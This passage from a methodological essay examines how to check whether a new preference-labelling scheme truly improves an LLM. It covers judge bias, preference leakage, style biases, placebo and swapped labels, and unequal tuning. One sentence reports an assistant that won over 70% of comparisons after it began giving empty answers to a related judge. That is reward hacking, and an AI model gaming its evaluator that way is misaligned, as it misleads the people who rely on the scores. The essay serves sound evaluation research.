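When the two models are equally good, the judge therefore reports a win rate for the favoured model that is above 50% by half the gap between the judge's two accuracies. A judge that is right 84% of the time when people prefer B and 76% of the time when they prefer A will report a 54% win rate for B. With accuracies of 85% and 75%, it would report 55%, which is why the measured 54% was corrected to 48.3% earlier. The judge's overall agreement with people does not reveal this bias, because it is 80% in a close contest either way.

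*Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation* (2026) puts the same problem into a Bradley–Terry model. In slightly different notation, the probability that the judge picks B is

logistic( θ_B − θ_A + γ + λ_B − λ_A )

where θ is a model's quality, γ is the advantage of being shown in a certain position, and λ is the judge's affinity for a model. Showing each pair in both orders deals with γ. The affinities are harder to remove, because they always appear alongside the difference in quality. For two equally good models, an affinity difference of 0.16 is enough to give 54%.

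### The same responses, rated and compared

The best-known evidence that an evaluation can favour one kind of feedback is the best-of-64 experiment by Bansal and colleagues. The reward model trained on choices had a large lead only when people chose between answers. The responses came from Alpaca-7B, a small assistant, and GPT-3.5-Turbo supplied the training labels: 24,600 ratings from 1 to 7 and 46,500 choices. The test used 553 new instructions.

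Crowd-workers compared the selected responses with answers from Davinci003, with one worker for each judgement. When they chose between the two answers, Alpaca's ordinary responses won 33.9% of the time, the ratings-trained selections 39.2%, and the choice-trained selections 45.1%. When they rated each answer on its own, the ratings-trained selections led the choice-trained ones by 0.7 points instead of trailing them by 5.9.

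AI supplied the training labels and people judged the results, so a shared taste between labeller and judge is an unlikely explanation. They did share a feedback format, and written explanations from a separate group of annotators suggest why it matters whether responses are compared or rated alone. One instruction asked for a fill-in-the-blank question that followed a long list of rules. Two of the three people who saw both responses together preferred the second, one of them because it turned the task into a riddle. Three people who rated that response alone gave it 2, 1 and 2 out of 7 for breaking the rules, while the first response got 4, 4 and 5.

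The human result is less certain than it looks. With 553 prompts, the standard error is about 2 points for each win rate and about 3 points for the difference between two win rates. The choice-trained arm's 11.2-point gain over ordinary Alpaca is clearly real, but the other three gains, of 5.3, 5.0 and 4.3 points, are each less than two standard errors from zero.

The claim that the format changes the result also depends on a difference between two differences. The choice-trained arm's lead fell from 5.9 points to −0.7, a change of 6.6. If the four win rates were independent and had no ties, the 95% interval for that change would run from about −2 to 15. With ties at the rates Bansal and colleagues found in their human labels, the interval would barely exclude zero, and using the same prompts throughout should narrow it further. The human experiment alone is therefore suggestive but not conclusive.

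The checks in the paper's appendix strengthen the case. The table shows the choice-trained arm's lead over the ratings-trained arm in percentage points.

| Setup | Who judged | Judged by choice | Judged by rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main experiment | People | +5.9 | −0.7 |
| A different type of reward model (RoBERTa) | GPT-3.5-Turbo | +3.4 | −5.7 |
| RoBERTa, with ratings converted into pairs | GPT-3.5-Turbo | +2.3 | −4.0 |
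| Alpaca fine-tuned on the selected responses | GPT-3.5-Turbo | +1.3 | −1.0 |

Each arm did better in its own format every time, and the same was true in all three prompt groups that the appendix reports separately. These checks overlap, since they reuse prompts and the second and third rows share a choice-trained arm, but chance is no longer a very good explanation. The third row also rules out the training objective as the cause, because both of its reward models were trained on pairs.

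The difference in the number of labels doesn't explain the pattern either. The choice-trained arm had nearly twice as many, but both sets covered almost the same responses. GPT-3.5-Turbo also labelled about 47% of the choices as ties, which training discarded, leaving roughly 24,600 usable choices, about as many as there were ratings. More importantly, extra data should help the choice-trained arm in both formats, but its lead disappears when the format changes. Extra data could explain part of that arm's average lead across the two formats, which was 2.6 points in the main experiment. In the third row, though, the choice-trained arm had about a quarter more usable pairs and was still slightly behind on average.

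The last row is the most relevant to the team with the 54% win, because it is the only one in which feedback changed the assistant itself. The format changed the result there by only 2.3 points, well within sampling error. For this team, the bias also works against the new model, B, because B learned from ratings while the judge chose between responses. The evaluation format therefore probably didn't create B's lead and may have hidden part of it.

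### When the judge is related to the training data

A judge may also favour a model for its writing style, most obviously when the judge wrote the answer itself. *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, an early study of the problem, found that GPT-4 was significantly better than two weaker models at recognising its own summaries. A judge's high scores for its own answers may partly reflect real differences in quality, as *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) points out, so they don't prove bias. If a judge preferred its own answer even where people had found the other one better, that would be stronger evidence.

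The team's judge probably wrote neither of the answers it compared, but it may be related to whatever produced the training data. Li, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Leakage*, studied three kinds of relationship:

- The same model produces the data and judges the result.
- One model inherits from the other, either because developers fine-tuned it from the other or because they trained it on the other's output.
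- The two models belong to the same family, such as two versions of GPT.

GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each wrote responses to the same 30,000 prompts. Separate copies of Mistral-7B and Qwen-2.5-14B were then fine-tuned on each set of responses. These copies are the "students" of the models that wrote their data. The three original models then judged the students against each other on Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval 2.0.

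On AlpacaEval, GPT-4o gave its own Mistral student a win rate of 55.1% against Gemini's student. Gemini gave GPT-4o's student 36.8% on the same prompts, so the two judges picked different winners. The midpoint is about 46%, and each judge's result is 9 points away from it, in favour of its own student. Li and colleagues express this as a leakage score, the average percentage by which a judge's win rate for its own student exceeds the midpoint. Here the score is 18.4%. In a close contest, it is about twice the shift in win-rate points.

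The next table shows how the score changed with the relationship. All results are for Mistral students of GPT-4o and Gemini, averaged over the two benchmarks.

| Relationship between judge and data source | Leakage score | Approximate shift |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% | 12 points |
| Source trained on the judge's responses | 19.3% to 22.3% | 10 to 11 points |
| Same family, same series | 8.9% | 4 points |
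| Same family, different series | 2.8% | 1 point |
| Same model, but it supplied only labels | 5.2% | 3 points |

Leakage also varied with the models involved. The leakage score between the students of GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 was close to zero for both Mistral and Qwen. In a check against three human annotators on 100 questions, Gemini showed the strongest bias towards its own students and Llama the weakest. One judge may therefore cause most of the disagreement, so the midpoint is only a rough estimate of the truth.

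The experiment in the last row of the table is the closest to a change in annotation scheme. Li and colleagues first fine-tuned Mistral on human-written data and sampled two of its responses to each prompt. They then had GPT-4o and Gemini each pick the better response, and trained one model with DPO on each set of choices. Training on a judge's labels passed on much less of its preferences than training on its responses did. A labeller can only choose between responses that the model being trained already gives, whereas a model that writes the training responses can pass on its own phrasing and layout.

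Even the 5.2% is uncertain. It is the average of 7.7% on Arena-Hard and 2.7% on AlpacaEval. If the two judges disagreed on 30% of the AlpacaEval prompts, chance alone would typically separate their win rates by about 2 points, so the 2.7% could easily be noise. In the main experiment, rewording the judge's instructions moved the Arena-Hard score for GPT-4o and Gemini from 28.7% to 38.7%, a larger change than the effect of the labels. Still, a 3-point shift would account for most of the 4-point margin in a 54% win.

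How much of this applies to the team depends on who did the labelling. If people labelled both arms, no labeller is related to the judge. Both arms also began from the same model, so any resemblance between that model and the judge should largely cancel out. If one AI model supplied both the ratings and the choices, both arms would pick up its preferences, and only a difference in how strongly the two formats pass them on could favour B. The worst case is a new scheme that replaces human labels with labels from a model related to the judge, because only B would then learn the judge's preferences. In the experiments by Oh and colleagues, where the same model labelled and judged, one assistant won more than 70% of comparisons after it had begun giving empty answers.

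### A shared taste for length, flattery or vagueness

Li and colleagues traced part of the leakage to style. When another model rewrote the students' answers to remove their style but keep their content, the leakage score for the GPT-4o and Gemini students fell from 17.5% to 9.0%. Removing the formatting had nearly the same effect. The judges mostly could not identify their own students' answers, but a small text classifier could tell the three groups of students apart with 82% accuracy. A judge can apparently respond to a familiar style without recognising its source.

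A judge and a labeller can share preferences even if they are unrelated models, because many models favour the same features. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, measured this with pairs of answers that differed mainly in one feature. For example, they had GPT-4o rewrite an answer to be vaguer, more flattering, or longer without adding information. They tested four reward models and three AI judges on 100 questions for each feature, and collected three human judgements per pair.

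People chose the padded answer 33.7% of the time, while the reward models chose it 60.1% of the time. For the answer with jargon, the rates were 20.9% for people and 47.5% for the reward models. The AI judges (GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro) chose the flattering answer about 75% to 85% of the time, and people chose it about 50% of the time. Across all five features, the reward models' choices differed from the human majority's on 39.4% of pairs.

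A preference like this becomes differential error when one model's answers have more of the preferred feature. Suppose A and B are equally good, except that B gives the padded answer on 70% of prompts and A gives it on the other 30%. A judge with the reward models' preference for length will choose B on 0.70 × 60.1% + 0.30 × 39.9% of prompts, or 54%. That is exactly the team's result, but people with the preferences measured in the experiment would choose B on only 43% of prompts.

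The new labels could cause such a difference in length if the preferred answers were longer than in the old labels. Bharadwaj and colleagues checked 2,500 examples from the reward models' training data for a link between the labels and the models' preferences. Human annotators chose the response with a list 65.5% of the time when the other had none, so a reward model could learn from these labels to score lists higher. But annotators chose the longer of two responses only about 46% of the time, and almost never chose a vague response over a specific one. The labels therefore explain the models' preference for lists better than their preferences for length or vagueness, which may come from earlier training or from features that tend to occur together.

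Newer judges are harder to sway, at least when one answer is clearly better. Zhou and colleagues added features such as length, flattery and a confident tone to the worse answer in each pair, or changed how they presented the pair. After these changes, 35.2% of GPT-3.5-Turbo's correct verdicts became wrong, compared with 10.2% of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's. Much of Claude's figure looks like ordinary inconsistency, because 384 of its verdicts went from right to wrong while 291 went from wrong to right. Its accuracy fell by only about 2 points, compared with more than 21 for GPT-3.5-Turbo. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) similarly found a strong bias towards wordy answers in cheap judges and none in the most capable of the fifteen it tested.

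These results are only partly reassuring, because two versions of the same assistant often give answers of nearly equal quality, and style then has more influence on the verdict. The pairs in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* resemble that situation more than pairs with a clear winner do. Accuracy on ordinary comparisons also doesn't reliably predict the risk. Zhou and colleagues tested two reward models that were both about 83% accurate on unaltered pairs, but the added features overturned 23.3% of one model's correct verdicts and 11.4% of the other's.

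### Which remedies work

Telling the judge to be impartial does little to reduce its favouritism. Li and colleagues tested several remedies with GPT-4 as the judge, on human-labelled comparisons that involved student models of GPT-4 such as Vicuna and Alpaca. They subtracted the judge's error rate when people preferred the favoured model from its error rate when people preferred the other one. The difference equals q₁ − q₀ if B is the favoured model.

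| Remedy | Gap in accuracy | What a true tie would look like |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17.8 points | 58.9% |
| Warn the judge against self-preference | 18.3 points | 59.2% |
| Ask for step-by-step reasoning | 15.6 points | 57.8% |
| Paraphrase the text before judging | 18.7 points | 59.4% |
| Subtract one overall estimate of the bias | 20.7 points | 60.4% |
| Estimate the bias from similar comparisons | 7.3 points | 53.7% |

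The best remedy removed more than half of the gap, but the rest could still turn a tie into a result very close to the team's 54%. GPT-4 and its students are old models, so the effects may differ in size with current judges. The contrast between the last two rows agrees with Fiedler's result on exam questions, where using the same correction for two models made the comparison worse.

Teams also commonly repeat the comparison with a judge from an unrelated family. This takes little extra work, and it would have exposed the disagreement between GPT-4o and Gemini. Han and Kim (2026), in *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, tested how far a team can rely on this check. Five models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google judged 4,000 Chatbot Arena comparisons between nine assistants, and every comparison also had a human vote. In 23 pairs of assistants, human voters clearly preferred one, by about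 60% to 40% or more.

Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite each picked the same winner as the human labels in 22 of the 23 pairs, and both got the same pair wrong, so neither could correct the other. GPT-6 Luna reached a statistically significant verdict on 14 pairs and was right on only seven. When it was required to agree with one of the other two judges, it was right on seven of eight, but 15 of the 23 pairs were left without a conclusion. The second judge helped by filtering out most of a poor judge's errors, but a team without human labels could not have told which judge was the poor one. The winning margin in all 23 pairs was also much larger than in a 54% win.

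A judge from another company isn't necessarily neutral. Relative to the human votes, Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Flash-Lite favoured their own provider's assistants, but Haiku did the opposite. Luna showed no preference for OpenAI's assistants and strongly favoured Anthropic's. All five judges scored assistants from Mistral and Alibaba lower than people did. Han and Kim also found that when Haiku, Luna and Flash-Lite each picked a winner, all three disagreed with the human vote in 15.8% of comparisons, against the 3.5% expected if their disagreements were independent. Each comparison had only one voter, so some of these cases must be votes that most people would reject. Either way, a unanimous verdict from these judges is weaker evidence than one from the same number of independent judges.

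Statistical models can adjust for biases that a team thinks to include. *OSCAR* (2026) includes terms for position, length and whether the judge is from the same family as the model it is judging, and its adjustment for position changed which model topped a leaderboard. But a statistical model fitted only to a judge's verdicts can't distinguish a preference for B's style from a preference for B's better answers unless someone supplies an assumption about one of them. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* makes this point about length, where the "debiased" score is right only if the assumption behind it is right.

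Human labels from the two arms supply the missing information. It makes more sense to put them straight into the prediction-powered estimate, which allows for whatever gap exists between q₁ and q₀, than to test for a gap first. With an accuracy of around 80%, the test would need nearly 800 labels to have an 80% chance of detecting an 8-point gap, the size that could explain the whole 54% win.

People can also favour a format, as the crowd-workers did in the experiment by Bansal and colleagues, so the team should have some people choose between A's and B's answers on some prompts and different people rate single answers on others. If B leads in both formats, a match between the format of the training labels and that of the evaluation can't fully explain its lead. The size of the lead will probably differ between formats, and a smaller lead under ratings isn't necessarily a sign of bias, since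 ratings produce more ties.

A third format is a detailed rubric, which can make differences easier to see. Baek, Hur and Kim (2026), in *AI Rater Discrimination Depends on Scoring Protocol in Complex Clinical Decision-Making*, had four AI models score the same diabetes treatment recommendations with and without a rubric for each patient. Some recommendations came from models given reference documents, and others from models given only the patient's case. Without a rubric, average scores on all seven questions fell between 74 and 78 out of 100. With a rubric, the gap between the two groups was 1.8 to 5.1 times larger. But the rubrics came from a clinical guideline. If the reference documents covered the same guideline, the rubric would favour the recommendations based on them, for much the same reason that choices favour a choice-trained model. A team that adds a rubric should therefore not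 copy it from the new scheme's labelling instructions.

If B wins when people choose between the two models' answers but loses when they rate each answer separately, neither result is simply wrong. Most users of an assistant see one answer at a time, which is a reason to give the ratings more weight. The choices matter more if the company expects users to compare its assistant with a competitor's.

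## Would more data or meaningless labels give the same gain?

If people prefer the new model, B, in both formats, a biased judge can't be the cause. But B's lead may still come from something other than better judgements. The new scheme may have produced more training pairs or used a more capable labeller, or the team may have searched longer for good settings. To check for these causes, the team has to choose carefully what to compare B with.

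### Matching volume, cost or compute

Two schemes are rarely equal in every respect. Suppose a training pair costs three times as much under the new scheme, so that the same budget buys 30,000 old pairs or 10,000 new ones. The team could run three different comparisons:

| Comparison | Old scheme | New scheme | Question | B's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volume-matched | 10,000 pairs, one pass | 10,000 pairs, one pass | Does the model learn more from each new pair? | 54% |
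| Cost-matched | 30,000 pairs, one pass | 10,000 pairs, one pass | Which scheme makes better use of the budget? | 47% |
| Cost-matched and compute-matched | 30,000 pairs, one pass | 10,000 pairs, three passes | Which scheme is better for the same money and the same amount of training? | 49% |

The win rates are invented, but real results could easily look like this. The new labels are better pair for pair, but the team would still do better to buy more of the old ones. In the second row, the old-label arm also takes three times as many training steps, which can help or harm a model regardless of the labels. In the third row, both arms take the same number of steps, and B regains 2 points.

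Compute also includes the work done before training. In the experiments by Oh and colleagues, active selection was much slower than random selection, so a compute-matched comparison would have counted even more against it.

The effect of extra data depends on how much the team already has. Sharma, Keh and colleagues (2024), in *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models*, trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama model to imitate example answers. Performance rose quickly at first, but using all the prompts was barely better than using a tenth of them. If preference data behaves the same way, a difference in volume matters most in small experiments, which researchers usually use to compare annotation schemes.

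### Seven ways to use the same toxicity ratings

In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) varied both the rating scale and the rule for handling disagreement. They recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany, and each person rated five responses to prompts related to gender. An uncensored model had written the responses, so some were offensive. The raters scored toxicity and four other qualities on a 5-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". This gave 5,475 toxicity ratings of 1,761 responses, or about three per response.

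Ali and colleagues then used DPO to train seven uncensored models of 1 to 14 billion parameters on different versions of these ratings. GPT-4o mini scored the toxicity of each model's answers from 0 to 1. The table gives the average change in this score from the untrained models. Ali and colleagues don't report how much data each arm trained on, so the label counts are inferred from their rules.

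| Scale | Rule for disagreement | Labels | Change in toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5-point | Keep every rating | 5,475 | −0.242 |
| 3-point | Keep every rating | 5,475 | −0.225 |
| Binary | Keep every rating except neutral ones | Fewer than 5,475 | −0.198 |
| 5-point | Average the ratings | 1,761 | −0.229 |
| 5-point | Majority vote | 1,761 | −0.158 |
| 5-point | Use one rater, chosen at random | 1,761 | −0.146 |
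| 5-point | Keep only unanimous responses | About 260 | −0.039 |

Requiring a consensus gave by far the weakest result, but it also discarded about 85% of the responses. Separating the two effects would require training a model on about 260 randomly chosen responses with their averaged ratings. If that model did equally badly, the problem would be the lack of data, not the choice of unanimous cases. Either way, the rule looks poor for a manager because it costs as much as keeping every rating.

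The number of labels explains the rest of the pattern less well. The averaged arm had one label per response, the same as the majority-vote and one-rater arms, yet it came close to the arm with three times as many labels. Preserving disagreement reduced toxicity 53% more than majority voting did, which is the result Ali and colleagues emphasise, and averaging reduced it 45% more. Averaging doesn't preserve disagreement, since a response rated 1, 3 and 5 gets the same label as one rated 3, 3 and 3. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from letting every rating influence the label.

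A majority vote often fails to do that, because three people choosing among five options may give three different answers. Ali and colleagues broke such ties at random, so the "majority" label was then one person's rating. This probably explains why majority voting did little better than picking one rater.

The averaged arm's success doesn't show that volume is unimportant in general, because the extra labels in the largest arm were for the same 1,761 responses. Labels for new responses might have added more. The comparison between averaging and using one rater holds the amount of training data equal but not the cost, because averaging uses three times as many ratings. For the same money, the team could have had one person rate each of 5,475 different responses. No arm tested this, so the experiment doesn't show whether a manager should pay for more raters or more responses.

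Tied responses don't form DPO pairs, so the number of labels is only a rough guide to the number of pairs. Averages tend to cluster near the middle of the scale, which probably gave the averaged arm more ties and fewer pairs than the one-rater arm. If so, its better result is even harder to explain by the amount of data. The 5-point scale's advantage, however, may come partly from having more pairs, because merging five options into three creates ties and the binary version also drops every neutral rating.

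Ali and colleagues made the 3-point and binary labels by recoding 5-point answers rather than asking people new questions, and they acknowledge that recoding may not preserve the answers' meaning. The result shows that discarding detail after collection makes labels less useful, but not that a 5-point question gets better labels than a yes-or-no question. People given only two options might answer faster, and those who would have chosen "neutral" would have to decide. The experiment also didn't train a model on direct choices between responses, so it provides little evidence about the switch made by the team with the 54% win.

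The paper reports a p-value of 0.014 for the 5-point scale's lead over the binary scale. It gives almost the same value for the 5-point scale's much smaller lead over the 3-point scale but calls that lead marginal, so one of the figures may be a misprint. The better arms reduced toxicity without losing general knowledge. On 1,000 general-knowledge questions, the average change across the seven models was +0.1 points with every 5-point rating and −1.1 points with the consensus rule.

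Training on the toxicity ratings cut toxicity by 0.243, while training on the same people's ratings of emotional awareness cut it by about 0.146, or 60% as much. Training on toxicity ratings raised emotional awareness by 0.068, not significantly different from the 0.083 gain from training on emotional-awareness ratings. Some overlap is natural because considerate answers are usually less toxic. But it's also possible that almost any preference training on these responses would make an uncensored model milder, and the experiment has no arm that could test this.

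### Placebo labels

The missing arm would use placebo labels, either shuffled or assigned at random. Everything else would stay the same, including the prompts, responses, number of pairs and training settings. Any gain in this arm would have to come from something other than the judgements.

In DPO, we can work out what random labels should do on average. Let m be the model's margin on a pair, meaning its implied reward for the first response minus its implied reward for the second. A coin flip makes each response the winner half the time, so the average loss is

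−½ log(logistic(m)) − ½ log(logistic(−m))

This is lowest at m = 0, where training starts, so on average random labels don't move the model from its starting point. A single fixed set of random labels can do more harm, because a model that sees it many times can memorise it. If the placebo arm clearly beats the starting model, the team should suspect its evaluation or its choice of checkpoint before crediting any labels.

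When both schemes train the same starting model on the same number of pairs, any placebo gain should appear in both arms and cancel out. A placebo arm is most useful when the team has compared B only with the starting model, or when the two schemes gave different amounts of data. It also helps to interpret a tie between A and B. If both clearly beat the placebo, they may be about equally good. If neither beats it, the experiment probably could not detect a difference in label quality.

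Yuan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Are Human-Aligned Models Models of Humans?*, used a placebo to separate two effects of preference training. They trained a Qwen model and a Llama model on human-written answers from Reddit and Stack Exchange that readers had voted on. One version of the training weighted every answer to a question equally, while another gave popular answers more weight. The second version made the models better at favouring popular answers in new pairs, but lowered the probability they gave to unseen human answers in general.

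Yuan and colleagues then randomly reassigned the same unequal weights among the answers to each question, ten times for each of the four combinations of model and website. All forty placebo runs lowered the probability of unseen human answers at least as much as the real weights had, and none increased the preference for popular answers as much. Unequal weighting itself therefore caused the loss, while the gain depended on the votes.

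Repeating the placebo ten times also gives a simple significance test. If the real weights were no better than random ones, they would come first out of eleven runs about 9% of the time, and first in all four combinations about once in 14,641 tries. A team with just one model and one dataset would need 19 placebo runs to reach the usual 5% threshold. Yuan and colleagues used weighted imitation instead of DPO, so the effect sizes may not carry over to DPO, but the same test would work there.

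### Swapped labels

A stricter check is to swap the winner and loser in every pair. *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels* (Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues, 2026) used this check to test whether a judge could pass on a preference through labels that have no visible connection to it. A neutral copy of Qwen 2.5 7B wrote five short lists of numbers for each prompt, and a second copy acted as the judge. The winning list was the one whose probability rose most when the judge was told it loved cats, compared with neutral instructions, and the losing list was the one whose probability rose least.

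After DPO on these pairs, the first model answered multiple-choice questions about its favourite animal. Its measured preference for cats rose by 5.47 compared with a control trained on a neutral judge's labels. Training with the labels swapped lowered it by 7.87. If the lists themselves or the extra training had caused the change, the preference should have moved in the same direction in both cases.

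The two results can be split into a part that depends on the labels' direction and a part that does not:

- Effect of direction: (5.47 − (−7.87)) / 2 = 6.67
- Shared effect: (5.47 + (−7.87)) / 2 = −1.20

A team can do the same with its new labels. If the model trained on swapped labels also improves on the starting model, much of the original gain did not depend on which response won. Labels that are right only slightly more than half the time should pass this test, so it can't rank two reasonable schemes. To rank them, the team would swap labels only on the pairs where the schemes disagree. This turns B's labels into A's, which is the relabelling experiment described earlier.

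The number lists in the cat experiment would look meaningless to any reader, yet the labels still carried a preference. The effect was weaker for pandas than for cats or lions, and the judge and the student were copies of the same model, which may make this kind of transfer easier. Even so, placebo labels should come from a random number generator, not from an AI model assumed to be neutral.

### When random rewards improved a model

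The best-known placebo result comes from *Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025), which used reinforcement learning to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B on mathematics. Rewarding correct answers raised the model's accuracy on MATH-500, a test of 500 problems, by 29.1 percentage points. Rewarding answers at random raised it by 21.4 points, only 7.7 fewer.

One of several proposed explanations is clipping, a rule in the training algorithm that limits how far an update can change the probability of each word. If the limit is 20%, a word with a probability of 2% can rise only to 2.4%, while a word at 90% can rise to 100%. The conference version of *Spurious Rewards* argues that this amplifies habits the model already has, even when the rewards carry no information.

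Another explanation is that the model had already seen the test. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on noisy rewards, describes an experiment in which Qwen2.5-Math-7B was given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem and reconstructed the rest for 54.6% of the problems, compared with 3.8% for Llama 3.1 8B. On a new test that neither model could have memorised, only correct rewards gave stable gains. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) also found that a chat template, the standard formatting around a prompt, greatly lowered the Qwen model's score before this training, and much of the apparent gain came from the model adapting to the template. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) found signs of memorisation in a newer Qwen model, but not in Llama or OLMo.

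Memorisation can't fully explain the gain, because random rewards have also worked on newly generated problems. In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained partly finished versions of OLMo 2, an open model, and tested them on synthetic arithmetic. When they replaced the training questions with random tokens but kept the instruction to solve a maths problem and show the reasoning, one version's score still rose from 20.5% to as much as 68.5%. Without that instruction, its score never went above 23%.

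Those are the best runs, and typical ones can gain much less. In another of their experiments, the best of 16 runs with random rewards rose from 13.5% to 80.0%, but the average gain was only 4.5 points, so the other 15 runs gained only about 0.4 points on average. The gain also depended on the starting model. Mao and colleagues trained two versions of OLMo 2, one from slightly later in its original training, on the same answers and random rewards. With answers from the later version, the earlier one gained 2.9 points on average and the later one gained 13.7.

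*Checking the Checkers* treats the cause as an open question, since the studies used different prompts, models and clipping rules. Whatever the cause, a placebo result from one model may not apply to another, so a team comparing labels has to run the placebo arm with its own starting model, training method and test. DPO has no clipping rule of this kind, and preference data isn't a set of maths answers, so there's no particular reason to expect a 21-point placebo gain from DPO. It would still be worth checking for a placebo gain when the starting model responds strongly to almost any training.

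### A more capable labeller

A new scheme often brings a new labeller, such as a newer AI model, and the gain may come from that model's ability rather than from how the team collected its feedback. Sharma and colleagues studied a version of this problem in a then-popular method that trained a model to imitate answers from GPT-3.5, then applied DPO with preferences from GPT-4. The second step raised win rates by more than 10 points for most of the models they tried, so AI preferences seemed valuable.

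They then trained the same models only to imitate GPT-4's answers to the same prompts. For every model, this worked at least as well as the two-step recipe. When GPT-4 supplied both the answers and the preferences, the preference step added little or nothing. GPT-4 judged the final models with the same instructions it had used to label preferences, which should have favoured the preference-trained models. The most likely explanation is that preferences had helped mainly because they came from a stronger model than GPT-3.5.

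Sharma and colleagues note that an AI labeller has to read two responses to choose between them, so collecting a preference can take more computation than writing an answer. People usually find choosing much easier than writing, so they warn against applying their result to human feedback.

Later work makes the role of labeller strength less clear, because a larger or more capable model is not always a better labeller. In *Your Weak LLM is Secretly a Strong Teacher for Alignment* (2024), a model with only 125 million parameters, trained for the task, provided preferences that worked about as well as human ones and sometimes better than GPT-4's. The small model and people perform about equally when they provide the same number of labels, but the small model would perform much better at equal cost.

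D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues, in *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2025), included a control for the strength of the model that wrote the winning responses. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct separately on several datasets built from the same 32,000 prompts. In one dataset, GPT-4 Turbo lightly revised Llama's response, and the revision counted as the winner. In the control, GPT-4 Turbo wrote the winning response from scratch. If access to GPT-4 Turbo were all that mattered, the two datasets should have worked about equally well.

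On MixEval-Hard, a test of difficult questions with known answers, the revisions raised the score by up to 7.65 points. The control lowered it with all four preference-training methods and raised it, by 2.45 points, only when the model imitated GPT-4 Turbo. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues conclude that small, relevant differences within a pair matter more than a strong source. But imitation did much better elsewhere, gaining 5.05 points on a second version of the test, against 5.95 for the revisions, and 7.0 points on length-controlled AlpacaEval, against 5.1. Sharma and colleagues' finding has therefore partly held up, and a new feedback scheme should still have to beat imitation of a strong model.

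If the team with the 54% win changed labellers when it changed formats, it could separate the effects of the two changes by having the old and new labellers each use both formats. If that is too expensive, it should at least collect a set of old-format labels from the new labellers.

### Unequal tuning

Tuning only the new arm gives it an advantage, partly through the same luck that helps the best of several schemes. If scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of 2 points, the best of ten equally good attempts would beat a single attempt by about 3 points on average. The advantage can be larger if the settings actually affect the score.

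D'Oosterlinck and colleagues' experiments show how much can depend on one setting. The table gives the best improvement on MixEval-Hard for each of two kinds of preference data. For the first kind, GPT-4 Turbo chose between two of Llama's own responses. APO-zero is an alternative to DPO that explicitly raises the probability of the preferred response and lowers that of the rejected one.

| Preference data | DPO | APO-zero |
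|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo chooses between two responses | +4.00 | +4.65 |
| GPT-4 Turbo revises one response | +0.55 | +7.65 |

Choices beat revisions by about 3.5 points with DPO, but revisions beat choices by 3 points with APO-zero. A team could therefore make either dataset look better by searching for the best method for only that one. Using the same settings for both doesn't fully solve the problem, because a team that has spent a year tuning DPO for its old labels would favor those labels by using its tuned settings.

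The choice of checkpoint also affects the measured gain. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues trained for 18 passes and tested the model after each one. With DPO on GPT-4 Turbo's choices, the best checkpoint gained 4.00 points and the average checkpoint gained 0.56. Reporting the best checkpoint for one arm and a typical one for the other would therefore create a gap of more than 3 points even if both arms were trained identically.

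Neglecting the baseline at test time can have the same effect. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) notes that Qwen's maths models are very sensitive to the prompt, so leaving out a standard instruction to put the final answer in a box can change the starting score substantially. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu examined the starting scores in several reinforcement learning papers, including *Spurious Rewards*, and argue that a trained model should at least beat the score the untrained model gets with a good prompt. A comparison of two schemes should likewise test the old scheme's model with the prompt and sampling settings that suit it best.

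The fairest approach is to give each arm the same number of attempts, choose the settings and checkpoint on a separate set of prompts, and test each arm once on the final set. A team that has already tested every checkpoint can compare averages instead of maximums. With the best method and checkpoint for each dataset, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues' revisions led GPT-4 Turbo's choices by 3.0 points on the first version of MixEval-Hard and 0.6 on the second. With the method that had the highest average over all checkpoints for each dataset, the lead was 1.3 points on both versions.

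## Does a gain on a small model hold for larger models and real users?

Suppose the 54% win survives all these checks. The team has then shown that the new labels improve one base model (the model that training starts from), with one algorithm and on one set of test prompts. But it wants to spend its labelling budget on a larger model with millions of users. The gain could shrink or disappear when any of five things changes:

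- Base model. Feedback can only teach a model what it doesn't already do. A scheme that rewards tidy answers will do more for a model that writes messy ones.
- Size. A larger model may no longer make the mistakes that the new labels correct, or it may learn distinctions that a small one can't.
- Training algorithm. In the experiments by D'Oosterlinck and colleagues, choices between two responses beat revisions with DPO and lost to them with APO-zero.
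- Prompts. The AlpacaFarm instructions are mostly single requests, while users also hold long conversations.
- Users. A judge reads one answer to somebody else's question. A user asks the question, acts on the answer and comes back the next day.

### Thirteen ways to clean preference data

In *Clean First, Align Later*, Yeh and Li (2025) compared 13 automatic methods for cleaning preference data by removing pairs that look unreliable or swapping their labels. They used four public datasets: Anthropic-HH, UltraFeedback, PKU-SafeRLHF and HelpSteer2. In the main experiment, they trained Llama-3-8B to imitate the preferred responses and then applied DPO, once with the original data and once with each cleaned version.

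They measured the results by the average score from a reward model that had played no part in the cleaning, and by a win-tie rate on 200 prompts judged by GPT-4o. The win-tie rate counts every tie as a full win, so two equally good models that tie on 30% of prompts would both score 65%. In the main experiment, the win-tie rate was above 50% in 45 of the 52 combinations of method and dataset, but the average reward rose in only 22. With one of the other training algorithms, the model trained on a cleaned dataset had a win-tie rate of 70.5%, while the average reward fell from 6.9 to 4.3.

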